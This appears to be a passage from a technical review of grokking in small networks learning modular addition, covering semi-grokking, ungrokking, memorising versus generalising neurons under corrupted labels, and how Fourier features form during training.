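At κ = 2.5, the loss has a minimum for each circuit. When the circuits are equally efficient, an even split has a penalty about 15% higher than either one alone, so a barrier lies between the two minima. The transition is therefore first-order, with hysteresis and no stable mixture. The toy model can produce a lasting mixture or hysteresis, but not both at the same κ. With κ above 2, gradient descent would never leave the memorising minimum, however much data there was, which is a reason to doubt that this case describes networks that grok.

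In the toy model, even an equal mixture of the two circuits doesn't give middling test accuracy. On each test example, the generalising circuit adds its weight to the right answer's logit and the memorising circuit adds its weight to a wrong one, so the network gets every test example right or every one wrong, depending on which weight is larger. Varma explains middling accuracy by proposing that real generalising circuits are more confident on some inputs than on others. A test accuracy of 55% would then mean that the generalising circuit outweighs the memorising circuit on 55% of the test examples. An ideal sum of cosines gives the right answer the same lead on every input, so the variation has to come from imperfect cosines or from the memorising circuit.

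### Two hundred runs near the critical size

The theory doesn't determine which case applies to a real transformer. Testing this is difficult because training takes a long time, results differ between seeds, and accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the circuits. Varma and colleagues therefore trained many networks, with 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, or 12 to 16% of the table. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, so that a few seeds with an unusually inefficient generalising circuit, or an unusually efficient memorising one, could be close to their own critical size.

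At the end of training, at least 6 of the 200 networks had clearly semi-grokked. One of them reached a test accuracy of 83% after several brief spikes, while its training loss kept fluctuating. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training set), or paused at several levels, before generalising fully.

Varma and colleagues looked more closely at one run with 1,532 examples. Its test accuracy rose to about 0.55 after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the weight norm suddenly dropped and the accuracy rose to 1. If training had ended at 15 million epochs, this network would have counted as semi-grokked.

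They suggest that gradient descent first found a mediocre generalising circuit, about as efficient as the memorising one, and later a better one that took longer to learn. They therefore guess that many semi-grokked networks would eventually have generalised fully, and they expect that many of those still at low accuracy would have generalised at least in part. On this reading, a plateau is a balance between the circuits the network has found so far, and it lasts until a more efficient circuit appears.

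This can take far longer than faster runs suggest. Networks trained on 30% of the table grok after about 10,000 epochs. Extrapolated to 12%, Kataria's scaling law predicts about 65,000 epochs, but the run at that fraction, with 1,532 examples, needed 18 million. Kataria fitted the law only to the 297 runs that grokked, which leaves out the slowest ones.

### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues also approached the critical size from above. They trained networks on the full table until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training on a random part of it. If that part is small enough, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising and the network should ungrok, meaning that its test accuracy falls back to a poor level.

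As predicted, test accuracy dropped sharply below a certain dataset size, which barely changed with the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, with 100,000 steps of further training, and most gave similar results. The result also counts against explanations in which grokking is only the discovery of a good internal representation, because these networks already had one and lost it even though the second stage of training added no new examples.

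For modular addition, they followed individual networks at seven dataset sizes from 390 to 1,494 examples, each about 25% larger than the last, with 10 seeds per size. Training accuracy stayed perfect throughout. Test accuracy fell to a poor level with the fewest examples and to a middling level at intermediate sizes.

Networks that had ungrokked reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights and ended at 0.7 had about 2,000. Final accuracy also varied smoothly with dataset size after ungrokking, but not when networks started from random weights.

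Varma and colleagues describe ungrokking as both a sharp transition and a smooth one. These descriptions are compatible if the change is continuous but steep, as at κ = 1.8 in the toy model. They also estimated how much each circuit contributed to the correct answer's logit, and found that the ratio of generalising to memorising contributions rose steadily across six orders of magnitude as dataset size increased. At κ = 1.2, this would require the memorising circuit's norm to grow a hundredfold while the dataset grew only about fourfold. Either κ is closer to 2 in these networks, or the estimate exaggerates the change.

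### Hysteresis or a slow search

With roughly 1,000 to 2,000 training examples, the outcome depends on the network's initial weights. Networks that already generalise keep most of their accuracy, while many that start from random weights still have low or middling accuracy after millions of epochs. This could be hysteresis caused by a barrier between memorising and generalising states, or training may take a very long time to find efficient generalising circuits.

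Training loss gives some evidence about which state is favoured. In every ungrokking run, the network that started from generalising weights ended with a lower training loss than one that started from random weights. If this loss includes the weight penalty, the networks with random starts had not reached the best available state. They might have been stuck behind a barrier or still moving towards that state.

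The run with 1,532 examples favours a slow search, because it left its plateau without any change in the training conditions. Each update used the whole training set, so random sampling of examples could not have pushed the network over a barrier. But the optimiser can become unstable on its own, and the spikes in some semi-grokking runs suggest that it did. A large enough instability might push a network over the barrier.

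The comparison between the two routes is also loose. The figure of 2,000 examples comes from a single network, and a network trained on the full table may have found a more efficient generalising circuit than one trained on 2,000 examples ever finds. The gap would then reflect different circuits rather than two states of the same one. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

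Longer training would help to separate the explanations. If the search is just slow, the dataset size at which randomly started networks reach 0.7 should keep falling towards 800 to 1,000. A second check would be to restore the missing examples, a few at a time, to a network that has ungrokked to middling accuracy. If its accuracy rises along the same curve by which it fell, hysteresis is unlikely to explain the gap.

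### Later experiments

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, come closest to a replication. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with 2,000 to 4,000 examples. Their networks had internal representations of 32 to 64 numbers, compared with 128 for Varma and colleagues. At every width, test accuracy was middling over a range of training set sizes spanning about 1,000 examples. For the widest networks, this range was 2,000 to 3,000 examples, and the narrowest needed about 4,000 for nearly perfect accuracy.

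These accuracies are averages over 11 seeds, so they don't show that individual networks had partly generalised. Huang and colleagues do show a single network, with width 32 and 3,000 examples, that semi-grokked, but they inferred its mixture of circuits from its test accuracy rather than measuring the circuits. They also place the critical size at the upper end of the middling range, where accuracy is almost perfect, so their figure of about 3,000 is not an estimate of the point at which the circuits are equally efficient.

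Huang and colleagues' smallest networks generalised partially for another reason. With a width of 8, a network could not store all 3,000 training examples. In some runs it first memorised some of them, and later its training and test accuracy rose together. Huang and colleagues call this "progression". It differs from semi-grokking because training accuracy never came close to perfect before test accuracy rose.

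The apparent critical size depends on the length of training. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put it at about 25% of the table, because none of their networks grokked with that much data or less in ordinary training. They trained for 15,000 to 30,000 epochs, less than 1% of the time the run with 1,532 examples needed. Their threshold may therefore reflect what a network can learn in that time rather than the point where memorising becomes the better solution.

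Singh and colleagues also made networks generalise below this threshold. They trained a student network on addition modulo 107 to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher network that had grokked addition modulo 113. The student generalised from 20% of the table, even without weight decay. A network with so little data can therefore reach a generalising solution quickly with such guidance. This doesn't show that ordinary training would favour the solution, since the teacher's outputs contain information that the labels lack.

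In another experiment, they took a network that had grokked one modulus and continued training it on the other. With data below the threshold, its accuracy on the new task also plateaued temporarily, staying near 92% before jumping to 100% at about 28,000 steps.

Their results are less favourable to the efficiency theory itself. The weight norm increased while their networks grokked, although the theory predicts that it falls as an efficient circuit replaces an inefficient one. But they used a modified loss function, so the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable.

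Longer training can also lower test accuracy. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained without weight decay whose test accuracy collapsed after about 10 million steps on an unchanged dataset. The efficiency theory relies on weight decay, so it does not cover this case. In the run with 1,532 examples, Varma and colleagues saw test loss rise again at 32 million epochs, long after the network had generalised. This rise may be related to the collapse, but they could not explain it.

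### Circuits in the logits and circuits in the neurons

Varma and colleagues separated the circuits by their effect on the output. With p = 113, a network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 problems, or about 1.44 million numbers. They treated these numbers as one long list and calculated how much of it consists of the 56 possible waves of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). They attributed this part to the generalising circuit and the rest to the memorising circuit, assuming that no third kind of circuit matters.

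They acknowledge that the method tends to overestimate the generalising circuit. On training examples, both circuits raise the right answer's logit, so the waves can include part of the memorising circuit's contribution. For example, suppose a network stores 12% of the table, giving the right answer a logit of 1 in those cells and 0 everywhere else. It has no generalising circuit, but the method still assigns it a generalising logit of about 0.12 for the right answer in every cell, including those it hasn't stored.

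The problem is worse in semi-grokked networks, where the method gave the memorising circuit large negative logits for the right answers on training examples, even though the circuit had stored those answers. Varma and colleagues attribute this to the same bias. They also note that the right answer's logit alone is a poor measure of a circuit's strength, because the training error depends on how far that logit exceeds those of the other answers.

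Even separating the logits perfectly would not show which neurons produce them. In the AXRP interview, Varma said that the two circuits certainly do not use separate sets of weights. The weights that hold much of a network's norm when it is memorising still hold much of it after the network has generalised, far more than chance would explain. Varma suggested that some weights start out large and both circuits use them.

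In a semi-grokked transformer, some hidden neurons could therefore carry waves while others store answers, or each of the 512 neurons could do some of both. These two kinds of network could have the same logits and test accuracy. Telling them apart would require measuring each neuron's Fourier spectrum and testing the effect of removing it. Neither Varma and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report doing this for their semi-grokked networks.

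## Networks trained on partly wrong labels: memorising and generalising neurons side by side

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, both measured neurons' Fourier spectra and removed neurons, in networks trained with random labels on some examples. Because no rule can predict these labels, a network that fits them and also gets unseen examples right must have memorised the exceptions as well as learned the rule.

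### The experiment and its phases

Doshi and colleagues trained Gromov's two-layer network with 500 squaring neurons on addition modulo 97 for 2,000 steps. They varied the training fraction from 10 to 90% and the share of corrupted labels from 0 to 90%, giving 323 combinations. They repeated this grid with different regularisers, methods that discourage a network from fitting noise. These included weight decay, at strengths up to 20, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

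They then sorted the networks into phases by their final accuracy on unseen examples and on the training labels, including the wrong ones:

| Phase | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Training accuracy if 35% of labels are corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | below 90%, but at least 105% minus the corrupted share | 70 to 90% |
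| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 105% minus the corrupted share | below 70% |
| Memorisation | below 90% | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Forgetting or confusion | below 90% | below 90% | below 90% |

In the inversion phase, test accuracy exceeds training accuracy because the network gives the true answer to some training examples with wrong labels. In the forgetting phase, the network generalises, then loses that ability as strong weight decay shrinks its weights towards zero. In the confusion phase, the network never performs well.

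These categories describe network behaviour, so "coexistence" does not mean two physical phases in equilibrium. The categories overlap when few labels are wrong. With 10% corruption, a network that ignores every wrong label has a training accuracy of about 90% and fits the definitions of both coexistence and full inversion. The definition of coexistence is more informative at 35% corruption, because a network must then reproduce at least 71% of the wrong labels to reach 90% training accuracy.

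Most of the detailed results come from networks trained on half the table, about 4,700 examples, with random labels on 35% of them (about 1,650). Without regularisation, training and test accuracy both came close to 100%. Weight decay of 5 led to partial inversion, and weight decay of 15 led to full inversion. Networks only memorised when they had very little data or very many wrong labels.

### The inverse participation ratio

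To find out which neurons carry Fourier features, Doshi and colleagues used the inverse participation ratio (IPR), a measure of how far a spectrum is concentrated on few frequencies. A Fourier transform turns a list of p weights into p coefficients û₀, û₁, …, one for each frequency from 0 to p − 1. The IPR of the list is

IPR = Σ|ûₖ|⁴ / (Σ|ûₖ|²)².

In other words, it is the sum of the squares of each frequency's share of the total power. Take p = 7 and compare a cosine of frequency 2 with a list that has a single nonzero weight:

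| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power shares of the cosine | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Power shares of the single weight | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0.14 |

The cosine appears at both 2 and 5 because frequencies k and p − k describe the same wave. The cosine's IPR is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, or 1 if the pair counts as one frequency. The flat spectrum has an IPR of 7 × (1/7)² = 1/7. A neuron that responds to only one cell of the addition table, like the one in Memana's counterexample, has a flat spectrum.

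The contrast is greater at p = 97. The cosine's IPR is still 0.5, while the single weight's falls to 0.01 and a list of random weights has an IPR of about 0.02. Doshi and colleagues averaged the IPR over each neuron's three lists of weights, two incoming and one outgoing.

A low IPR shows only that a neuron carries no clear wave. The neuron may store answers, or it may do nothing, as a target-agnostic neuron might.

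### Two peaks and the pruning test

In the coexistence phase, the distribution of IPR over neurons had two peaks, one at low IPR and one at high IPR. Doshi and colleagues proposed that the low-IPR neurons memorise the wrong labels and the high-IPR neurons generalise. They tested this by pruning, or removing neurons one at a time from a trained network.

Removing the lowest-IPR neurons first steadily lowered accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on unseen examples and on correctly labelled training examples stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, the share of labels that were correct. Removing the highest-IPR neurons first lowered accuracy on both the test set and the correctly labelled training examples, while the network kept reproducing the wrong labels for longer.

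Together, the two results are much stronger evidence than the histogram. Removing one group of neurons mainly damages the network's memory of the exceptions, while removing the other mainly damages its ability to apply the rule. Both groups were in the same trained network, so the result cannot come from pooling networks that generalised with networks that memorised.

In a network of 500 neurons, the unwanted waves left over from squaring do not cancel exactly. Doshi and colleagues found that, with little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons also help to cancel them. Removing these neurons therefore has two opposing effects on test loss, and the loss did not rise or fall steadily as they were removed. Accuracy does not show this because it depends only on which answer has the highest score.

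Accuracy can also hide memorising neurons altogether. In the partial inversion phase, removing the highest-IPR neurons raised accuracy on the wrong labels. The network had stored more of those labels than it reproduced, but the generalising neurons outweighed the memorising ones. The same competition appears in the output scores, which, for an example with a wrong label, peak at both the true answer and the wrong label. The wrong label's peak is higher in the coexistence phase, about equal in partial inversion and much lower in full inversion.

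### How regularisers change the two groups

Weight decay shifted the IPR distribution upwards, leaving fewer low-IPR neurons at a strength of 5 and almost none at 15. Dropout had a similar effect. Doshi and colleagues explain this by redundancy: there are only 48 distinct nonzero frequencies modulo 97, so 500 neurons can provide about ten copies of each, and the rule survives the loss of a few neurons better than stored answers do.

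BatchNorm standardises each neuron's output over a batch of examples and then multiplies it by a learned factor. With BatchNorm, low-IPR neurons instead remained common even in full inversion, but their factors were smaller than those of high-IPR neurons. Networks can therefore ignore the wrong labels equally well with few memorising neurons or with many that have little influence. Part of BatchNorm's effect may come from training on small batches, which favoured inversion even without BatchNorm.

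The regularised networks also passed through coexistence before inversion. They first reached high accuracy on both training and test examples, then later unlearned the wrong labels, which made training accuracy drop suddenly. A network stopped before this drop would appear to have a lasting mixture. The unregularised networks kept both groups of neurons to the end of training, but 2,000 steps are too few to establish that they would have kept them indefinitely.

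The short training time could also explain why stronger weight decay allowed networks to generalise from smaller training fractions, even though Varma and colleagues predict that weight decay does not change the critical dataset size. Weight decay speeds up grokking, so it would lower the smallest fraction that succeeds within 2,000 steps even if the critical size stayed the same.

### Rule and exceptions within the same neuron

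In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained ReLU networks with up to 4,097 hidden neurons for 200,000 steps on addition modulo 113. They compared two ways of extracting the rule from networks trained on partly wrong labels.

The first method kept only whole neurons, chosen by IPR or by how strongly a neuron can affect the output. This improved test accuracy somewhat, mostly when few labels were wrong. The second method kept every neuron but only one frequency in each. Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each neuron's outgoing weights and removed all other frequencies from its three lists of weights. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network's test accuracy was nearly perfect, while a network made from the discarded frequencies still reproduced most of the wrong labels.

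Choosing the right neurons worked less well than filtering, which suggests that the rule and the exceptions did not occupy separate neurons. Filtering only the chosen neurons also worked less well than filtering the whole network, so the rejected neurons must have carried part of the rule. Yet the neurons were partly specialised. In sufficiently wide networks, the best set of neurons for generalising did not overlap with the smallest set that could reproduce the wrong labels. The neurons seem to differ in how much they contribute to each task, with many contributing to both.

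Filtering uses the experimenter's knowledge that the solution consists of waves, but it keeps each wave's phase as the network learned it. The outgoing phase was close to the sum of the two incoming phases, as the exact solution requires. Random weights would not have this property, which suggests that filtering did not supply the rule itself. Similarly, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports that idealised networks built from the phases of trained ones reached 95.8% accuracy, although the trained networks, which had learned from heavily corrupted labels, reached 0.40%.

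Liu and Lu also provide better evidence that the combination lasts. At their usual settings, weight decay removed 0.01% of every weight at each step. Over 200,000 steps, this would shrink a weight by a factor of nearly 500 million if training did not replenish it. The network retained both the rule and the wrong labels, so the training error must have been maintaining them.

A network can also store exceptions by making small changes to neurons that already do something else. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that models that learned wrong answers to sums such as 3536 + 4028 stored them by slightly altering the activity of particular neurons, while keeping the broader structure of the calculation. Restoring the neurons' earlier activity removed much of the memorisation and returned accuracy on other sums to 100%.

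A solvable model shows that no division of neurons is necessary at all. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, consider a very wide network whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so that no neuron can specialise. A share of the training labels is random and a simple rule determines the rest. For their purposes, one can describe how strongly training on one input affects the output at another by

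K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²,

where ρ is the similarity of the two inputs, and μ₁ and μ⋆ depend on the neurons' nonlinear function. With 10,000 numbers per input, two different random inputs typically have a similarity of about 0.01 in size. The squared term is then only 0.0001, but for an input compared with itself it is 1. It lets the network correct its answer to one training example with almost no effect on others, while the first term carries the rule. Both terms come from the same neurons. The strength of regularisation sets the balance between them, and for some nonlinear functions, including ReLU, the network can store nearly all the exceptions and still generalise well.

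### Sparse and dense subnetworks in parity learning

Merrill and colleagues found a different division of neurons in networks trained on correct labels. They trained a network of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples to determine the parity of three hidden positions in a string of 40 bits. They used weight decay and repeated the run with five seeds.

Merrill and colleagues measured how many neurons the network relied on by removing those with the smallest incoming weights until any further removal would have changed a prediction. Before grokking, the network needed a large part of its neurons. When test accuracy rose, the number dropped by orders of magnitude, and in the five final networks it was 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. This is about the size one would expect, because three bits have eight combinations and eight neurons can each recognise one. They also constructed a solution with six neurons.

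The sparse group's weights were of ordinary size until shortly before grokking, when they began to grow rapidly. After grokking, the sparse group alone could reproduce the whole network's predictions on test examples, and the rest of the network performed worse than before.

The division into two working subnetworks does not last. Once the sparse group takes over, the dense group loses its influence, and weight decay drives most of the dense group's neurons towards zero. The final network somewhat resembles the mixed phase of Rubin and colleagues, with a few specialised neurons among many nearly inactive ones. But the number of specialised neurons matches what the parity calculation needs, and the experiment does not show that this number depends on the amount of data, as a lever rule would require.

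It is also uncertain whether each neuron in the dense group was memorising. Merrill and colleagues did not test which training examples each neuron supported, and they describe the group as "not exactly memorizing". Their evidence for that description comes from a separate experiment in which, before it grokked, a transformer learning addition could solve its training examples with the two numbers swapped.

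### Why wrong labels produce a split at any dataset size

Doshi and colleagues provide direct evidence that one network can contain two groups of neurons with different functions. However, the wrong labels can lead to both groups persisting for a reason unrelated to the critical dataset size.

In the main example, a network that only memorised would have to store about 4,700 answers, while one that has learned the rule needs to store only the roughly 1,650 exceptions. The rule alone cannot fit those exceptions, and storing every answer uses more weight than necessary, so combining the rule with memorised exceptions can be the best single solution. More data does not remove the need to memorise, because a larger training set with the same share of wrong labels contains more exceptions. In the coexistence that Rubin and colleagues describe, by contrast, every neuron has the same two possible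 states, and feedback keeps them equally favourable.

Liu and Lu came close to testing this explanation when they gave a network the same incoming weights for both numbers. Such a network cannot distinguish 3 + 6 from 6 + 3, so it cannot store different wrong labels for the two. With randomly corrupted labels, it failed to memorise all the wrong ones, and the coexistence phase did not appear. When Liu and Lu gave mirror-image examples the same wrong label, the phase appeared. They also found fewer high-IPR neurons in networks with more wrong labels, as one would expect if memorising the exceptions takes up neurons that could otherwise encode the rule.

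A more direct test would hold the number of wrong labels fixed while adding correctly labelled examples. If the memorising group stays about the same size, it probably exists to store the wrongly labelled examples. If its share changes mainly near the critical dataset size, that would be harder to explain by storage alone.

### The same test with correct labels

With correct labels, the pruning test needs a different marker, because the rule fits every training example. The experimenter would have to compare training cells with unseen cells, leaving out the mirror images of training cells. Removing a generalising neuron should reduce the right answer's lead in both groups, whereas removing a memorising neuron should reduce it only in the training cells. Removing an inactive neuron should have little effect on either group. The lead is a better measure than accuracy because a training cell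 that both circuits answer correctly may stay correct when one circuit is removed.

Near the critical size, the two groups would also have to pass the tests for a stable mixture, using IPR instead of overlap. For example, the share of neurons in each group should end up the same whether training starts from random or generalising weights. Even then, this mixture would differ from the one Rubin and colleagues calculated, in which the second group is target-agnostic.

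Bi and colleagues studied networks trained on correct labels near the transition and found strong statistical evidence against a smooth crossover. But they described each network by a single number and did not determine the order of the transition.

The nearest case at the level of neurons is in Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. In Tian's theory, once the outgoing weights have fitted the training data, each neuron at first learns independently. Its incoming weights climb a landscape whose height measures how strongly the neuron's output is related to the labels:

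E(w) = ½ |Ỹᵀσ(Xw)|².

Here X contains the training inputs, w the neuron's incoming weights, σ the nonlinear function and Ỹ the labels minus their average. For squaring neurons trained on the full addition table modulo an odd number p, Tian proves that every peak of this landscape is a single-frequency wave. These peaks remain when the number of training examples is proportional to p log p. Tian also proves that memorising peaks can replace them in an extreme case where all the training examples have the same answer.

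Tian suggests that both kinds of peak may exist between these cases, and that this may occur in semi-grokking. Experiments on addition modulo 127, with 20% of the table and no wrong labels, support the idea. At learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the networks found Fourier features. At 0.005, they found much higher peaks in the landscape that did not generalise. Small steps apparently kept the weights near a generalising peak, while larger steps let them move to a higher one.

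This means that individual neurons trained on correct labels can reach either of two outcomes, but the comparison is between training runs and does not show both kinds of neuron in one network. If neurons in the same network did end on different peaks, their starting weights and the learning rate could be the cause, since the neurons do not yet influence one another at this stage. They do in a later stage, where Tian proves that once squaring neurons have learned some frequencies, the landscape for the remaining neurons has peaks only at the missing frequencies. This resembles the feedback from the discrepancy in Rubin and colleagues' theory, but it spreads neurons over the frequencies rather than keeping memorising and generalising peaks at equal height.

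## Partly formed Fourier features during training

In Tian's theory, neurons move gradually towards single-frequency waves. Partway through training, some neurons may therefore show clear waves while others show none, which is also what a mixed phase would look like. The exact solution for modular addition provides a standard for measuring each neuron's progress.

### How closely trained neurons match the exact solution

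In Gromov's solution for squaring neurons, the phase φ₃ of each neuron's outgoing wave equals the sum of its two incoming phases, φ₁ + φ₂. For any other phases, the part of the neuron's output that helps with addition is proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

If the phases are off by 60 degrees, the neuron contributes half as much to the right answer's score, and if they are off by 90 degrees, it contributes nothing. A neuron can therefore have three perfect waves without helping the network add. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how concentrated a neuron's spectrum is but ignores phases, so it does not detect such cases.

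In the networks that Gromov trained, the phase error clustered strongly around zero. The clustering was tighter with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts each weight's step size and applies weight decay, than with plain gradient descent. The trained networks also needed fewer neurons for perfect accuracy than the exact solution with random phases, because training adjusts the phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better.

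The waves were less pure than in the exact solution. The average IPR rose slowly from the start of training, sped up as test accuracy rose, and kept rising quickly after test accuracy reached 100%. It then levelled off below the exact solution's value. Gromov attributes the gap to noise in the weights, which decreases with more training and data. The same average could result from every neuron being slightly impure or from a few neurons having no clear wave.

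*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar pattern for sums of four numbers modulo 11, in a network of 5,000 neurons trained on half of the possible problems. The average IPR rose throughout training, but test accuracy rose late.

Some impurity is unavoidable in ReLU neurons. He et al. prove that training also pushes a neuron's weights towards multiples of its main frequency. The strength of this push falls roughly with the square of the multiple, so at three times the main frequency it is about a ninth as strong. An IPR somewhat below the maximum therefore does not mean that a ReLU neuron is only partly formed.

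### The Fourier circuit before test accuracy rises

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that a transformer builds most of its Fourier circuit while its test accuracy is still low. They took the five frequencies that the finished network used and calculated two losses throughout training. For the restricted loss, they kept only those frequencies in the network's outputs. For the excluded loss, they removed them and measured the error on the training examples, to see how much the network's performance on those examples depended on them.

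For the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell together with the training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the waves. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the test loss stayed flat. The network was increasingly using the waves even for examples it had already memorised. The test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

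For about 8,000 epochs, then, this network combined a growing general rule with a shrinking store of memorised answers. Like the logits that Varma and colleagues analysed, the two losses describe the whole network, not individual neurons.

Nanda and colleagues found that in 433 of the trained network's 512 hidden neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. Any cutoff would divide the neurons into two groups, even if the share explained by one frequency varied continuously, so this count does not establish two distinct populations.

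### How one frequency comes to dominate a neuron

He et al. derived equations for the earliest part of training in a network with squaring neurons and very small starting weights, trained on the full table. At this stage, all answers have nearly the same score regardless of what any single neuron does, so each neuron develops almost independently of the others. The different frequencies within a neuron also grow independently.

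In their network the two input numbers share the same incoming weights. Three quantities therefore describe each frequency in a neuron: the height α of the incoming wave, the height β of the outgoing wave, and the misalignment D, which is twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase. They change approximately as

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D.

According to the first two equations, tall waves grow faster than short ones. Growth is fastest when D is zero and half as fast when D is 60 degrees. If D is above 90 degrees, the waves shrink until their phases have turned enough to bring it below 90. According to the third equation, the phases turn towards alignment if α is less than 2β, which is true when the two waves start at the same height.

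Random starting weights give each neuron a little of every frequency, or 11 frequencies when p = 23. If they all start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron with high probability, as He and colleagues prove. In their simulations, a larger starting amplitude also helped a frequency dominate. They compare the process to a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting amplitude and phase.

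### Two neurons that finish at different times

The same equations show how neurons can get out of step. Suppose that D is zero and that α = √2β, a ratio that the equations preserve. They then reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ², with the solution

1/β(t) = 1/β(0) − 2pt.

Take a neuron A with a starting height of 0.002 and a neuron B with 0.001, and call a neuron tuned once its wave reaches 0.1. Time is in units of 1/(2p):

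| Time | 0 | 250 | 490 | 750 | 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height in neuron A | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.100 | tuned | tuned |
| Height in neuron B | 0.001 | 0.0013 | 0.0020 | 0.004 | 0.100 |

Neuron A's wave starts only twice as high as neuron B's, but it is 51 times as high by the time A is tuned. For the next 500 time units, about half of the total, a snapshot would show one tuned neuron and one that seems to have learned almost nothing, even though both follow the same equation and end up tuned.

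Neuron B also passes through the intermediate heights quickly. It needs 900 units to reach 0.01 and only 90 more to reach 0.1. In a large network with varied starting heights, most neurons would therefore be either tuned or still very small at any moment, and a histogram would have two well-separated peaks long before training finished.

The table's rows could also describe two frequencies within one neuron. The stronger frequency starts with 80% of their combined power and has more than 99.9% by time 490. A neuron's IPR can therefore rise as abruptly as its wave height.

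How much neurons differ in their timing depends on the activation function. Small ReLU weights grow roughly in proportion to their size, and at the same rate of growth neuron B would need only 18% longer than neuron A. He and colleagues report that with squaring neurons, the few whose phases start well aligned often grow so fast that they dominate the output, and the others never grow enough, whereas their ReLU networks trained more evenly.

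### When part of the table is missing

He and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on 75% of the table for p = 23, with strong weight decay. It first learned the training cells whose mirror images were also in the training set. After about 1,000 steps, it answered these correctly but got all the other training cells wrong. It memorised those later.

At the end of this memorisation stage, test accuracy was about 70%, although the network had learned no general rule. The network uses the same weights for both input numbers, so it got a test cell right whenever the cell's mirror image (the same two numbers in reverse order) was in the training set, and failed on every other test cell. In a random split, about 72% of test cells would have their mirror image in the training set, which accounts for nearly all of the network's success. Mirror images cannot explain the performance of Varma and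 colleagues' semi-grokked transformers, because their training sets were too small to contain the mirror images of many test cells.

By step 2,200, the neurons were only partly formed, with a dominant frequency beginning to emerge among smaller amounts of other frequencies. He and colleagues call this a perturbed Fourier solution. In the next stage, the dominant frequencies kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main influence, and test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

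The same neurons in this network therefore held both the beginnings of the general rule and the disturbances that made the network memorise its training cells. Gromov, by contrast, saw no periodic structure while his network was first overfitting, so the amount of Fourier structure in a memorising network probably depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the training fraction.

### From the output layer to the hidden neurons

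The equations of He and colleagues explain why neurons differ in speed, but they apply to the full table, where there is no test set. Tian explains why the hidden neurons may wait before they start at all. Let F be the table of hidden-neuron outputs for the training examples, V the outgoing weights and Y the labels. Apart from a correction that removes averages, the pull on the hidden outputs is

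G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ.

The first factor is the network's remaining error, and the second carries that error back through the outgoing weights, V. V is random at the start of training, so the gradient reaching the hidden layer is mostly noise. In the first stage, which Tian calls lazy learning, the outgoing weights fit the training labels using nearly random hidden outputs. By the end of this stage, the network has memorised its examples without learning any features.

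What happens next depends on weight decay. Once the outgoing weights have settled, the pull is approximately

G ≈ η / [(Nc₁ + η)(nc₂ + η)] × ỸỸᵀF̃,

where η is the strength of weight decay, N the number of hidden neurons, n the number of training examples, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The tildes mean that each column has had its average subtracted. Without weight decay, the fit becomes perfect and the pull disappears. With it, a small error remains, and that error carries information about the rule.

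Tian tested this on addition modulo 71, training networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on 40% of the addition table. In results averaged over 15 seeds, the networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. Grokking without weight decay is still possible if the hidden neurons receive large enough updates before the outgoing weights have settled. On this view, Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay because their initial learning rate was large.

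In the second stage, the part of G that acts on a neuron depends only on that neuron's own output. Its incoming weights w then follow

dw/dt ∝ ∇E(w),

so they climb the landscape E whose peaks, for the full table, are single-frequency waves. The derivation assumes that different neurons' outputs are nearly uncorrelated, which held to within 8% throughout the runs modulo 71.

Neurons begin to affect one another in the third stage. When two of them respond in similar ways, a term in the exact equations pushes them apart. The landscape also changes as the network learns frequencies, so a neuron that starts late may learn a missing frequency or have little remaining error to drive its learning.

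Tian shows that 2p − 2 suitably chosen neurons with complex-valued weights can represent modular addition exactly, or 140 neurons when p = 71. A wide network with 2,048 neurons could solve the task with most of them unused.

### Neurons that never grow

Weight decay can turn a difference in speed into a permanent one. Wang and colleagues derived equations much like those of He and colleagues, starting from the statistics of the training data without assuming in advance that Fourier waves matter. For each frequency in a neuron, let the complex numbers U, V and W give the height and phase of the two incoming waves and the outgoing wave. While the weights are small,

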